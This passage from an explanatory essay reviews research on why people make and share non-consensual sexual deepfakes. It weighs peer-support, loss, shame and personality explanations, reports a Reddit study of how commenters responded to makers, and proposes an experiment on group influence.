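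Members of MrDeepFakes had made some of the same excuses. Jesse called his pictures "art", as some members had, though he had sent them round a workplace in revenge. People who shared fakes with friends and colleagues also made these excuses, so the excuses can't come only from a specialist forum.

Some victims also played down what had happened to them. One called it "a very stupid joke that went too far", and others said that at least nobody had hit them. Three went to the police, who took no action and, in one case, told the woman to delete the photo. None of the makers had faced legal consequences. A maker who thinks the matter isn't serious may therefore be repeating the views of people around him, including some police officers.

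The excuses people give afterwards are weak evidence of what caused the act. Jesse, for example, said he had known at the time that he could hurt the woman and had been "out of control" with anger. He may have decided only later that the pictures were art.

### Loss, shame and fantasy

Flynn and colleagues explain much of this through male peer support, the theory that some men's friends make abuse of women seem normal and justified. The psychologist David Ley objects to accounts centred on misogyny and thinks loss, shame and fantasy explain more cases.

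Loss explains Eugene's and Jesse's behaviour well, since both acted after a painful break-up. Eugene's target was also a man, which makes misogyny a poor explanation in his case. But loss explains why someone is upset better than why he responds by making a sexual fake. Women go through break-ups too, yet in the 2023 survey men were more than twice as likely as women to say they had made a deepfake video (1.5% against 0.6%). Any explanation based on loss has to account for this difference, and ideas about what men are entitled to from women are an obvious possible reason for it.

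Shame and fantasy hardly appear in the Australian interviews. Sexual pleasure isn't among the four main motives the researchers identified, perhaps because all the interviewees had shared the images, and perhaps because it is awkward to mention to an interviewer.

Anonymous posts give a different impression. Le and Döring (2026), in *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography*, found 134 Reddit posts in which people described their own experience of a sexual deepfake, and 30 of the writers were makers. In five of the seven discussions the researchers studied closely, the maker's main aim was sexual gratification. One young man, who fits Ley's three explanations almost perfectly, had been bullied, thought little of himself and had recently been rejected by a girl he liked. He made fakes of her, shared them with nobody, deleted them and then felt so guilty that he considered suicide.

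Ley's objection is therefore stronger for people who make fakes in private than for those who share them. Private makers may well be the larger group, but nobody has counted them reliably. Neither side explains the most common answers in the newer survey well, because people who want to try a tool or show off need not feel grief, shame or hatred of women, though they do have to care little about the person in the picture.

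### How Reddit users answered makers

Le and Döring also read 269 comments in seven discussions to examine how other people responded. They chose these discussions because the opening posts were detailed and drew many replies. In their study, bystanders are people who learned about a fake without making it or appearing in it.

| Who posted | Subject of the post | Main responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
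| Maker | Guilt about fakes of a girl he liked | Sympathy, advice on becoming a better person |
| Maker | Excitement about fakes of his female friends | Curiosity about the tools |
| Victim | Fakes of her that strangers had spread | Practical advice, sympathy |
| Victim | Fakes of her that her partner had made | Advice to leave him, some excuses for him |
| Bystander | Her partner's fakes of other women | Blame for the partner, advice to leave him |
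| Bystander | His brother's fakes of women they knew | Condemnation, advice to confront or report him |
| Bystander | Blackmail of his cousin with fakes | Advice, some doubt about the cousin's story |

Commenters condemned makers mostly in discussions started by bystanders, where the maker wasn't taking part. When a man found fakes of women he knew on his brother's computer, commenters called the brother's behaviour dangerous and criminal. But when a maker wrote about his own excitement, many people asked which tool he used, and some told others how to get similar results.

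Commenters sympathized with the guilty maker, praising him for feeling remorse and telling him not to do it again. Their response discouraged the practice, perhaps more effectively than condemnation would have, since he had already condemned himself. The excited maker's readers encouraged it, and anyone who came across that discussion could come away thinking the practice was acceptable and knowing how to do it.

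The seven discussions do not establish that Reddit users simply follow the tone of the opening post. Only two began with a maker, and the posts came from 54 subreddits with subjects as different as pornography and legal advice. People who read about pornography may have been more tolerant to begin with than people who read confessions. Some of the stories may also be invented.

### Selection or influence?

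Several findings suggest that makers differed from other people before any group could have influenced them. In the studies by Fido and colleagues, people with more psychopathic traits, such as callousness, judged deepfakes more leniently and were more willing to make them. Psychologists usually regard such traits as fairly stable, so a forum is unlikely to have created them. Seven of the ten Australian makers had also abused real sexual images. Flynn and colleagues link this overlap to encouragement from friends, but it could equally mean that these men would mistreat people with whatever images they had. The overlap also weakens their suggestion that easy tools have drawn in people who would not otherwise have committed this kind of abuse.

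*Exploring a potential link between personality traits* complicates this evidence. It found that callousness and similar "dark" traits had only a small association with heterosexual men's willingness to make sexual deepfakes. Once the analysis included attitudes to sexual assault, these traits no longer predicted willingness, but beliefs that excuse or play down sexual violence did. Men were also more willing when the target was a celebrity than when she was someone they knew.

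If beliefs matter more than personality, other people have more room to influence these men, because people learn beliefs from others. But the finding can't show where the men learned them. A man might pick up such excuses on a forum, from friends or at home, or adopt them after deciding what he wanted to do. Both studies also measured what people said they would be willing to do, and many who say yes to a hypothetical question would never act on it.

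There is less direct evidence of influence, and most of it comes from makers' own accounts. Luca spoke of "peer pressure" and of wanting to be "one of the boys". According to *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), the small number of American teenagers who had made fake nudes of their peers also gave peer pressure as a reason, along with arousal, curiosity, revenge and bullying. These accounts deserve some weight, but blaming friends is also a way to deny responsibility. People also choose their friends, so a man with callous friends may have been callous before he met them.

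None of the studies cited here follows the same makers over time or experimentally varies a group's norms. The 4chan data on makers who had first met a teacher came closest to following makers over time, but had no comparison group. The experiments on attitudes varied the victim, the maker's relationship to the victim or the purpose of the image, and left out the audience.

On this evidence, selection probably explains most of the willingness to make a sexual deepfake, while groups have more influence over whether someone shares it and whether he acts on his doubts. Louis remembered that no one had told him not to send the pictures. In Deon's group, a couple of people objected but lost the argument.

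An experiment could test this without asking anyone to make a fake. Researchers could show people the same post by a maker, followed by either admiring or disapproving replies, and then ask whether they would share the image, report it or object. If the answers differed depending on the replies, that would be evidence of influence, at least in the short term. To find out whether the influence lasts, researchers would have to question the same people a year or two later and ask which groups they had joined or read since.
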